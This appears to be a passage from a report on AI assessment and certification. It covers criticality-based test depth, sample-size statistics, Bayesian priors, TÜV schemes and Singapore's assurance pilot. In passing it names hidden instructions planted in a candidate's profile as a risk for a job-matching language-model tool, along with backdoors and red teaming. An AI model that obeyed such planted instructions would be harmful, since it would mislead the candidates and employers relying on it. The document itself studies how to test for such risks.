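The schemes define grades of depth but mostly don't specify who needs which one. *Certification of AI systems*, a 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, says that the more critical a system is in its application, the more detailed and thorough the tests should be. Criticality depends on the risk to human life and other legally protected interests, and on how far people can intervene. A ranking tool that automatically rejects job applicants is therefore more critical than one used by recruiters who read every application.

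The white paper varies the depth of assessment more than its breadth. Systems with low criticality may not need certification, but for those that do, six groups of minimum criteria always apply, including safety, non-discrimination and privacy. In the Fraunhofer catalogue, by contrast, a low protection requirement removes a whole dimension from the assessment.

The rule rests on the same comparison of cost and expected harm as the decision to start measuring. A further step in an assessment is worth taking if

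H × (p₁ − p₂) > C

Here H is the harm from a serious fault that the assessment misses, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that such a fault remains undetected before and after the step, and C is the cost of the step. If H is €2 million and a larger test cuts the probability from 4% to 1%, the test is worth up to €60,000. An analysis of the model's parameters that then cuts it from 1% to 0.8% is worth only up to €4,000. For a system that could cause €50 million of harm, the same analysis is worth up to €100,000.

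The formula supports the rule but also shows the rule's limits, because criticality affects only H. The value of a step depends equally on how much it reduces the probability of missing a fault, and some steps reduce that probability very little, even when the stakes are high.

### High stakes without a mature test method

Suppose a town wants driverless shuttle buses. A mistake could kill someone, so the rule requires a very deep assessment, which includes checking whether the software recognises people in unusual clothing, in fog or behind a pram. The assessor may have the budget for this but lack a method that could give a conclusive answer.

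*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) proposes a way to map such gaps. Its Certification Readiness Matrix has a row for each phase of a system's life and for its surroundings, such as the organisation that uses it. The columns cover security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell has a score from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (fully auditable).

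The example scores are based on ten talks at a workshop in October 2021. Traceability, risk management and, in part, performance scored highest, because auditors could largely adapt existing methods. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. These include the properties that matter most for the shuttle.

Berghoff and colleagues warn that they scored from experience and intuition, without detailed rules. The scores also tend to be high because each cell shows the best result from any of the talks. One speaker described a lane-keeping system that steers with just a few artificial neurons, and people can follow in detail how they work. A high score for that system would not make the shuttle's much larger network easier to interpret. Even the lane-keeping system uses a more conventional neural network to process the camera images. The matrix leaves out bias, privacy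 and human oversight.

The scores are also more than four years old. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published by manage it on 27 November 2026, reports that Germany's TÜV testing organisations are making AI certification part of their regular operations. This is a sign of progress, but certification can become routine before all the methods behind it are mature. An assessor should update the matrix for the system being assessed and base each score on a named test method.

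An assessor who has to go deep may do so where it is easy. The shuttle's assessment could have 400 pages on traceability and four on robustness, and still be labelled thorough. It would be better to change the system so that its safety depends on something the assessor can test. The town could limit the shuttle to 15 km/h on a fixed route and add a conventional emergency brake triggered by a distance sensor. Engineers could assess the brake with established methods, and the town would rely less on the neural network. If no such change is possible, the assessor should report that safety has not been established, and the town should not run the shuttle without a driver.

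### Small harms to very many people

A system that seems to have low criticality can still harm many people if it has enough users. For example, a job site suggests vacancies to 10 million people. Only the user sees the suggestions, and anyone can ignore them and search the site by hand. But if a fault hides a suitable vacancy from 1% of users, and one in 500 of those users would have got the job, 200 people miss out on a job. An employer ranking 300 applicants for a single post could harm far fewer people.

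The two factors in Heesen and colleagues' definition do not explicitly include the number of people affected. An assessor can account for this number by setting H to the total harm across all users. Users can intervene by searching for vacancies by hand, but most have no reason to try because they don't know that a vacancy is missing.

This system needs depth in some components and not in others. A fault that affects 1% of users is easy to miss in a small test, so the assessor needs many cases from all the main occupations and regions. Testing also needs to continue over time, because a single update can introduce a fault for all 10 million people. The assessor could ask the site to run automated checks after every update and compare the suggestions with the full list of vacancies. White-box access would add little, since the site's logs already record who saw what. An assessment like this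 may cost only a fraction of a cent per user, whereas the same amount of testing could be unaffordable for a tool with one customer.

### A provider that refuses access

A hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. The model is critical, but its provider offers only documents. The hospital can still run a black-box test on its own past patients, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. With this test, it can measure how often the model underestimates an emergency, but a backdoor or a rare failure would be much harder to find.

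Providers can have good reasons to refuse to share a model's parameters, since people could copy or misuse a leaked model. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. Assessors could run their analyses through a remote interface that never releases the parameters, which the researchers call de facto white-box access. Assessors could also develop tests on a mock version of the model and have the provider run them on the real one, or work in a secure room at the provider's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle sensitive information on site.

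None of these arrangements is perfect. An interface that returns too much detail could let someone reconstruct the parameters, and Casper and colleagues regard the right design as an open research problem. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried protected evaluations, but only on small systems that were not in production. Even so, these arrangements leave a provider with fewer legitimate reasons to reject every such offer.

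Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the financial auditing standard ISA 705 as a precedent. That standard is more cautious than their wording suggests, because it reserves adverse opinions for cases where the auditor has evidence that the accounts are materially wrong. An auditor who can't obtain enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. AI assessors would benefit from the same distinction, because "we could not establish that the model is safe" and "the model is unsafe" are different findings.

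For a critical use, however, the hospital can require positive evidence of safety rather than wait for proof of a fault, and it can stop using the model if the provider withholds that evidence. The assessor should avoid quietly issuing a pass at a lower grade. If the model needed AAL-2 and the assessor reports "AAL-1 achieved", the provider has gained a certificate by refusing access. The report should state the depth the assessor considered necessary, the depth the provider allowed and the questions left open as a result.

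A customer can only use this leverage if it has an alternative supplier or can manage without the system. Otherwise, access may depend on the law. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a joint white paper with TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent tests of frontier AI and an internationally binding safety framework. Both organisations represent or serve companies that sell testing, so they have an interest in the outcome. But a legal duty would also remove a disadvantage for cooperative providers, which bear the cost and risk of a deep assessment while competitors can refuse one.

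## How much testing supports a claim

An assessor can calculate the amount of testing more exactly than any other component of depth. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the weld camera misses fewer than 1% of cracked welds. In each test, the assessor sends one cracked weld past the camera, and the camera fails if it accepts the weld. The number of tests needed depends on the claimed failure rate and the confidence required.

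### Tests without a failure

If the camera misses a share p of cracked welds, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To make the claim with confidence C, the assessor needs enough tests that such a camera would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

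n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% and C = 95%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the camera has to pass 299 tests. Other claims need the following numbers of tests, all without a failure:

| Failure rate below | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If no test fails, the number of tests needed to support a claimed maximum failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by that rate. Claiming a rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

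An assessor can also use the formula to find what miss rate a completed test supports. If the camera misses none of 50 cracked welds, the assessor can claim only that its miss rate is below 5.8%, which is not enough to show that it meets a limit of 5%. If it misses none of 2,000, the assessor can claim a miss rate below 0.15%.

Collecting the cases can take more work than running the tests. If one weld in 500 is cracked, the factory has to produce about 150,000 welds to supply 299 cracked ones. The assessor could make cracked welds on purpose, but these may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

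A camera that misses 1% or more of cracks would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. This does not mean that a camera that passes has a 95% probability of missing fewer than 1% of cracks. That probability also depends on what the assessor knew about the camera before the test.

### Allowing for failures

A rule that allows no failures will reject many good systems. A camera that misses 0.5% of cracks is twice as good as the claim requires, but has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. The assessor can allow a few misses in exchange for a larger sample. All three plans below support the claim of fewer than 1% missed, with 95% confidence:

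| Misses allowed | Tests | Chance of passing if the camera misses 0.1% | Chance of passing if the camera misses 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The larger plans protect the factory and the provider, since a bad camera has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of the three plans. If the provider believes its camera misses only 0.1% of cracks, 473 tests are probably worth the extra cost.

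### Separate claims for groups

Tests that support a claim about all cracked welds provide little evidence about a rare type. If one type of steel accounts for 10% of the sample, only about 30 of the 299 tests involve it. Thirty tests without a miss support only a claim that the miss rate for that steel is below 9.5%. To claim a rate below 1% for each of five types, the assessor needs 299 tests of each, or 1,495 in total. The same applies to claims about each of five groups of people.

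Testing five types of steel separately also gives more chances for a lucky pass. If the camera misses exactly 1% of cracks in every type, the chance that at least one type wrongly passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error of 5% by five, so each type has to pass at 99% confidence. That takes 459 tests per type, or 2,295 in total.

The assessor needs this correction when publishing five separate findings, but not when the camera must pass on all five types to pass overall. In the second case, a camera that is bad on one type can wrongly pass overall only if it wrongly passes the test for that type, and the risk of that is at most 5%.

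### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the conditions of use, that the assessor judges every result correctly and that the system does not change. Each assumption can be false without the results showing it.

**Independence.** If the assessor takes ten nearly identical photographs of each of 30 welds, the sample contains about 30 cases, not 300. Failures can also cluster in time, for example while a lens is dirty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such clustering with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows directly after another failure. The chance of n tests without a failure is then:

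(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, this reduces to the ordinary formula. If half of all misses directly follow another miss, a camera that misses 1% of cracks has a 22% chance of passing 299 tests, and the assessor needs about 590 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. If λ is 90%, the camera has a 73% chance of passing 299 tests.

**Conditions of use.** Suppose the camera misses 0.2% of cracks under day-shift lamps and 5% at night, and the factory makes a third of its welds at night. Overall, the camera misses 1.8% of cracks. If the assessor tests only by day, the camera still has a 55% chance of passing all 299 tests.

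**Correct judgement.** An assessor who takes welds from production needs a human inspector to find the cracks first. Both the inspector and the camera may miss hairline cracks. If the inspector overlooks half the cracks that the camera misses, the test records only half the camera's failures, and 299 results with no recorded failure support a miss rate below about 2% instead of 1%.

**The system must stay unchanged throughout the tests.** If the provider retrains the model after 200 tests, the next 99 test a different system, even if the provider only repaired a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. In their view, the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired software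 for a long time without a failure.

### TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI method

The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has based an audit scheme on this kind of statistics. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme, which the company has developed since 2019 with researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Its central part is a test of whether the AI system works in its intended setting, and it also covers secure software development, ethics and data protection.

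The provider first defines the application domain by describing how the system's inputs arise in practice, setting technical requirements such as image resolution, and stating how to draw a sample. With the sampling instructions, an assessor can test a general description of use, and an outsider can repeat the test.

The sampling rule can change what a score means. In an example from the white paper, a system checks painted metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% red. On a random sample of production, the system could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. To reach 80% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

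The provider then sets minimum performance requirements, based on the system's purpose, its legal duties and the harm that errors could cause. Finally, a statistical test checks whether the system meets these requirements on independently drawn data that the developers have not inspected. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that must exceed 90% accuracy. If it gets 94 of 100 cases right, it does not pass, because a system with 90% accuracy would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. With 188 of 200 right, the accuracy is still 94%, but the probability falls to 3.2%, below the usual limit of 5%, so the system passes.

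The company's auditors have met several faults that would make such a calculation meaningless:

| Fault | Why the result misleads |
|---|---|
| The test data come from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but the provider plans to sell the system across Europe | The test covers only part of the application domain |
| Developers imitated certain operating conditions with image filters | The system never encountered the real conditions |
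| Images from one video are in both the training and the test data | The model has already seen near-copies of the test images |
| Developers selected or rescaled the input features before separating the test data | Information from the test data influenced the model |
| The test set is too small | A good score may be luck |
| The developers overlook the cases in which the model performs badly | A good average hides a systematic weakness |

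Some of these are forms of data leakage, in which a model benefits from information it would not have in real use. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a case from 2017, when researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation data, and the model could recognise features of individual patients. Performance fell after the researchers separated the data by patient. A larger sample split in the same way would only have made the inflated result look more certain.

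The method still depends on judgement, because the application domain is described in a text and two assessors could draw different samples from it. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest relying on how an average informed user would understand the text, as courts do in product liability cases. They do not report how many audits revealed each fault, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often. The certificate is also private, outside the AI Act's official assessments, and several of the paper's authors work for the company that sells it.

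### Why testing alone can't support very low failure rates

A few thousand tests may be enough for the weld camera, but systems whose failures could kill many people must have far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see a single failure.

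Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. But flight control software handles about ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save little time. Butler and Finelli also examined repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For six programs from an earlier experiment, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

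Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In their analysis, if someone with no earlier knowledge of a program watches it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is 50%. Even 50% confidence in a billion failure-free hours would therefore require watching the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They did not regard such reliability requirements as absurd. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours still gives a probability of about 10% that at least one occurs within 30 years.

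Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula for failure-free tests to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a test. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To claim a rate no higher than this with 95% confidence, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so claims about them need fewer miles:

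| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

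The 11 billion miles in the last row would give a car that really is 20% safer than human drivers an 80% chance of proving that its death rate is lower. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. The closer the car is to human performance, the more miles it needs. A car only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant asked why the study assumed only 100 cars, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But cars in ordinary use expose the public to the risk that the test should have ruled out first. Strigini (2025) replied on the list that the study also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Few companies would leave their driving software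 unchanged for 14 years.

The failure rate below which testing becomes useless depends on the system and the available evidence. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They also noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the procedure for judging results rather than the number of tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its highest safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

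### Combining tests with earlier evidence

An assessor often knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference turns that knowledge into a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates those probabilities with the test results.

Suppose the assessor has reviewed how the provider developed the weld camera and is 90% sure that it misses at most 0.1% of cracks. The remaining 10% covers all higher miss rates. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. In the worst case, a good camera misses exactly 0.1% and a bad one misses 1%. After n tests without a miss, the odds that the camera is good are:

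(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which the camera reaches after 83 tests. Without the earlier evidence, the assessor needed 299. The saving depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior confidence that the camera misses at most 0.1% | Tests needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

A prior of 95% would make testing unnecessary, so assessors have good reason to distrust a prior that comes from the provider. If the assessor accepts a prior of 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the 83 tests justify 68% confidence instead of 95%.

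The calculation used the worst case because the assessor had no evidence of how bad a bad camera would be. If the assessor had assumed that bad cameras miss 10% of cracks, eight tests would have been enough, because cameras that bad are easy to catch. Cameras that are only slightly worse than acceptable are more dangerous because they usually pass.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids such hidden assumptions. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90% sure of at most 0.1%". The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats Kalra and Paddock's calculation with this method. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough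 to claim that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the same claim requires 476 million miles, compared with 275 million in the original calculation.

The conservative method is very sensitive to failures. Kalra and Paddock's approach needs about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, and about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance. With 43 deaths and a prior confidence of 90%, the conservative method needs 79 billion miles. The worst prior in this case assumes that good cars are almost perfect, so each death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

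An assessor can't reuse the worst-case prior from one problem in another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen for one kind of claim can give an overly optimistic answer for another.

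Assessors can also use conservative inference to decide how much testing an updated system needs. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. Even if the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

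A long run without failures can reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear power plant safety system that may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor who sees a 5% chance that failures cluster. As tests without a failure accumulate, the conservative confidence that the system meets the requirement first rises, then falls towards zero. Even a system that meets the requirement would eventually fail, so the longer a very long test continues without a failure, the more it suggests that the cases are too easy or that the checks overlook failures. The assessor could plant a few known failures to see whether the checks catch them.

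### What could justify the prior

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as safe as intended. They also expect it to help if a system has simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as a separate monitor that stops a car. The driverless shuttle's emergency brake is a similar mechanism.

Most providers cannot offer good enough historical evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development process that has succeeded in all n earlier projects. For someone with no other knowledge, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A prior of 90% for the weld camera would therefore require eight earlier cameras from the same process, all with miss rates of at most 0.1%. Showing this for each camera would take 2,995 tests without a miss, at 95% confidence, or a long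 and well-documented period of use.

The new camera would also have to resemble the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software projects, and a new neural network or type of steel could make the earlier cameras' history irrelevant. In their 2011 article, they added that engineers still did not agree on what they could claim about a system's reliability only because its developers had followed the practices in IEC 61508.

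Certificates for quality management are therefore weak grounds for a prior of 90%, because they do not show what share of certified providers' products meets a particular failure rate. Without such statistics, an assessor should calculate the number of tests needed for several priors, as in the table for the camera. If the verdict differs between priors of 50% and 90%, the assessor should run the larger number of tests. Any of the provider's test results that helped to justify the prior can't also count among the 83 tests, because that would count the same evidence twice.

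### When to stop testing

Before the first test, the assessor should write down the claim, the conditions, the sample size, the number of failures allowed and any prior. Changing the plan afterwards can undermine the stated confidence, even if every calculation is correct.

Suppose the plan requires 299 tests without a miss, but the camera misses one crack. Because 473 tests with one miss support the same claim, the assessor runs another 174. This gives a camera that misses 1% of cracks a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The chance rises to about 9% if the assessor is also willing to continue to 628 tests after a second miss.

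An assessor who wants this flexibility can plan for it. For example, the camera could pass if it misses no cracks in 368 tests. If it misses exactly one, the assessor continues to 555 tests, and the camera passes if it misses no others. This plan keeps the risk of a wrong pass below 5%. Under any of these plans, the assessor can stop as soon as the camera has missed too many cracks to pass.

Any remaining time should go where the verdict is still open. Suppose the camera must miss fewer than 5% of cracks in each of three conditions, and the planned tests give these results:

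| Condition | Misses | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 0 of 299 | A miss rate below 1%, so the camera passes |
| Night shift | 3 of 100 | A miss rate below 7.6%, so the claim is not established |
| Dirty lens | 20 of 100 | A miss rate well above 5%, so the camera fails |

The daytime result is already sufficient, so more tests by day would only make it more precise. With a dirty lens, a camera that met the limit would miss 20 or more cracks less than once in a million such tests, so repeating that test is pointless. The factory could clean the lens more often, and the assessor could then test the camera at the new cleaning interval.

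More tests could change the verdict for the night shift. If the camera's true miss rate at night is 3% of cracks, the assessor needs about 600 new tests to give it an 80% chance of passing. The new round needs its own written plan. Because it gives the camera a second chance to pass, it should use a stricter error limit, and the assessor should report both rounds. If 600 more cracked welds would cost too much, the factory could install brighter lamps instead, but the assessor would then have to restart testing under the new lamps.

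## Systems without a fixed task

The weld camera has one task, so an assessor can derive the metrics from that task and the test conditions from the factory. A large language model can summarise a medical report, score a job applicant, write software and translate a contract. Each of these tasks has its own kinds of error, so an assessor can't derive the tests from a single task. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as email or a database. Agents are harder still to assess because the steps they will take may not be known beforehand.

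### The model and the application

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from Fraunhofer IAIS, separates the assessment of a foundation model, which is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks, from the assessment of an application built on it. The first examines whether the model itself is trustworthy, and the second examines whether the application does its particular job correctly.

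The application has a purpose, so an assessor can choose which properties to assess and which tests to use, as for any other system. Mock and colleagues compare this with programming. A team that lets a foundation model write some of its code has no reason to drop the tests it would run on code written by people. If the provider of the ranking tool replaces its model with a language model, the fairness requirement is still high and the paired-CV test still applies.

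A general model is harder to assess than a system with a fixed task. Carmakers can describe the roads, weather and speeds a driving function has to handle, and testers can systematically search those conditions for the function's weak points. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to write such a description for a foundation model. Evaluators instead compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A benchmark can help a hospital choose which models to try, but the model that answers the most medical questions correctly may not be the most reliable at copying numbers from a patient's report.

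| | General model | One application |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the tests | Possible harms and general abilities | The task, the users and the consequences of errors |
| Typical tests | Benchmarks, red teaming, tests for dangerous abilities | Realistic cases, paired inputs, checks of each processing step |
| Who can run them | The developer, and outsiders with enough access | The deployer, or a tester it hires |
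| What can make the results out of date | A change to the model | A change to the model, the instructions, the data sources or the tools |

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested applications rather than models. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had deployed applications and 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and someone other than its builder or deployer had to test it.

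The deployers first decided which risks mattered. Some rated every risk on a comprehensive list, which is useful when a regulator may ask for reasons. Others began with what mattered most to the organisation and the people affected, which was often faster but meant they might have to justify their decisions later. The company behind a Malaysian customer service chatbot worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities, while a company that screens job candidates worried about bias. Across the pilot, the most common concern was inaccurate or incomplete output.

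Testers used benchmarks for only five applications, mainly to check for general risks such as toxic content, because no public dataset contains the questions that employees ask about their own bank's procedures. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. They adapted historical records, invented realistic cases, simulated rare situations and wrote attacks. Most ended up with a few hundred test cases.

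A few hundred cases can reveal common faults but not rare ones. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, but the formula for failure-free tests gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is 63%.

The organisers did not ask for the test results. The pilot therefore shows how testers worked, but not how well the applications performed.

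### Tests inside the processing chain

One of the 17 applications summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples at Changi General Hospital. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it widely without a person checking every summary. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) identifies wrong facts and recommendations that depart from the guidelines as the two main risks. The hospital also doubted the automatic score it had been using to judge the summaries. A score that gives every fact equal weight can be high even when the number of polyps is wrong.

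The testing firm SoftServe checked the facts and the recommendations separately, using about 100 anonymised reports for which experts had recorded the right answers. Because the guidelines consist of rules, SoftServe could write them as an ordinary program that derives the recommendation from the facts. The work took the two teams around 30 hours.

In some cases the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong. Suppose a guideline calls for an early return visit if a patient has at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more. A patient has six polyps, the largest 12 mm, and the application reports only two. Its recommendation is still correct because of the large polyp. A tester who checked only the recommendation would miss the counting error, which would lead to a wrong recommendation for a patient with six small polyps.

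SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time appeared much more accurate than extracting them all at once. Its own program lacked rules for a few unusual cases. The accuracy figures are confidential, but even 100 correct recommendations out of 100 would support only the claim that the error rate is below 3%. The tested version also differed slightly from the original, because the hospital had changed the application's instructions to make it list the facts in a format the scripts could read.

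Tests inside the chain also help when an application looks up documents before answering. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the testing firm's work on Singapore Airlines' website assistant, a separate project with IMDA. Resaro used 2,800 questions and split each answer into individual claims, so "You need a visa and a passport valid for six months" counts as two. Precision was the share of the assistant's claims that the correct answer supported, and recall was the share of the correct answer's claims that the assistant included.

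Resaro then measured whether the assistant had retrieved the right documents and whether its answer was faithful to them. Suppose the assistant tells a passenger the wrong baggage allowance. It may have accurately repeated an outdated page, which a better language model would not fix, or it may have retrieved the right page and invented a number, in which case a better search function would not help. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports, from the firm Verify AI's test of a chatbot in the pilot, that testers who see only the final answers can't easily distinguish the two.

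### A job-matching tool and what followed the pilot

The pilot led to a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, as AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports. One of these applications is a feature of the SEEK group's job site JobStreet. When a candidate opens a vacancy, a language model explains how well the candidate fits and how to stand out.

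The case study, *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, lists four main risks: invented facts, undesirable content, hidden instructions in a candidate's profile, and bias. The testing firm AIDX created fictitious candidates in three industries, and SEEK's staff paired them with real vacancies, ran the pairs through the system and sent AIDX the outputs. To find invented facts, AIDX checked each claim in the output against the candidate's profile. It also reworded profiles without changing their substance, to see whether the advice stayed the same. This part of the test used 100 candidates and 900 reworded profiles.

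To test for bias, AIDX made copies of profiles that differed in race, gender or sexuality, language, or the prestige of a candidate's employer or education, about 5,000 profiles in all. A second language model scored how far the advice changed. AIDX takes a changed response as confirmation that the added attribute affected the system, but trivial changes in wording can also change a language model's response. Suppose rewording alone materially changes the advice for 8% of profiles. If changing race does so for 9%, race has little effect beyond that of rewording, but if the figure is 25%, race has a large effect. Assessors can use the reworded profiles to make this comparison and should report both figures.

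AIDX did not test age, religion, nationality, marital status or disability, so even a perfect result would not show whether the tool discourages older candidates. The case study publishes no scores, but it reports that when a profile contained harmful content, the system often carried on mechanically with its task instead of steering away from the content. AIDX regards this as a lack of judgement, though for a tool with a single purpose it may sometimes be the safest response. The work took AIDX 40 working days and SEEK four.

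Deployers also need to know which testers are competent. AI Verify Foundation announced an accreditation programme for testing firms on 18 May 2026 and has since named the first accredited firms. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a firm's competence within a documented scope. Accreditation does not guarantee that the systems the firm tests are safe.

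Singapore is also trying to make the tests themselves more uniform. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* explains how to test for five risks and gives guidance on how much testing different contexts require. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

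### Using a model as judge

A script can check the number of polyps in a summary, but not whether an email sounds like a promise of investment returns. People can judge this, though not for tens of thousands of emails. Many testers therefore give the output to a second language model with instructions on how to rate it. In the pilot, testers did this for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the foundation's text and table differ by one).

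The instructions have to define the property precisely. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean either that the source supports a statement or that nothing in the source contradicts it. If a CV says only that someone worked at a bank, the statement "She led a team at the bank" meets the second definition but not the first.

In the pilot, PwC tested software that drafts emails to Standard Chartered's wealth management clients. PwC turned the bank's requirements into questions for a judge model, such as whether a draft contained promissory words. To check the judge's ratings, human experts rated some of the same drafts. Running the models cost a few hundred dollars, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), but PwC spent about 520 hours on the project and the bank spent about 100. The published account does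 not state how often the judge and the experts agreed.

That figure matters, although raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy if few emails break a rule. An assessor should measure the judge as a classifier, using the experts' ratings as ground truth, and can then correct its results:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of the emails that break a rule and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 12% of a large sample, the true failure rate is about (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. If it flags 5%, all the flags could be false alarms. The judge would flag 5.75% of emails if 1% broke the rule and 5% if none did, so its results alone can't establish that fewer than 1% break the rule. The assessor would need experts to review the flagged emails and a sample of the rest.

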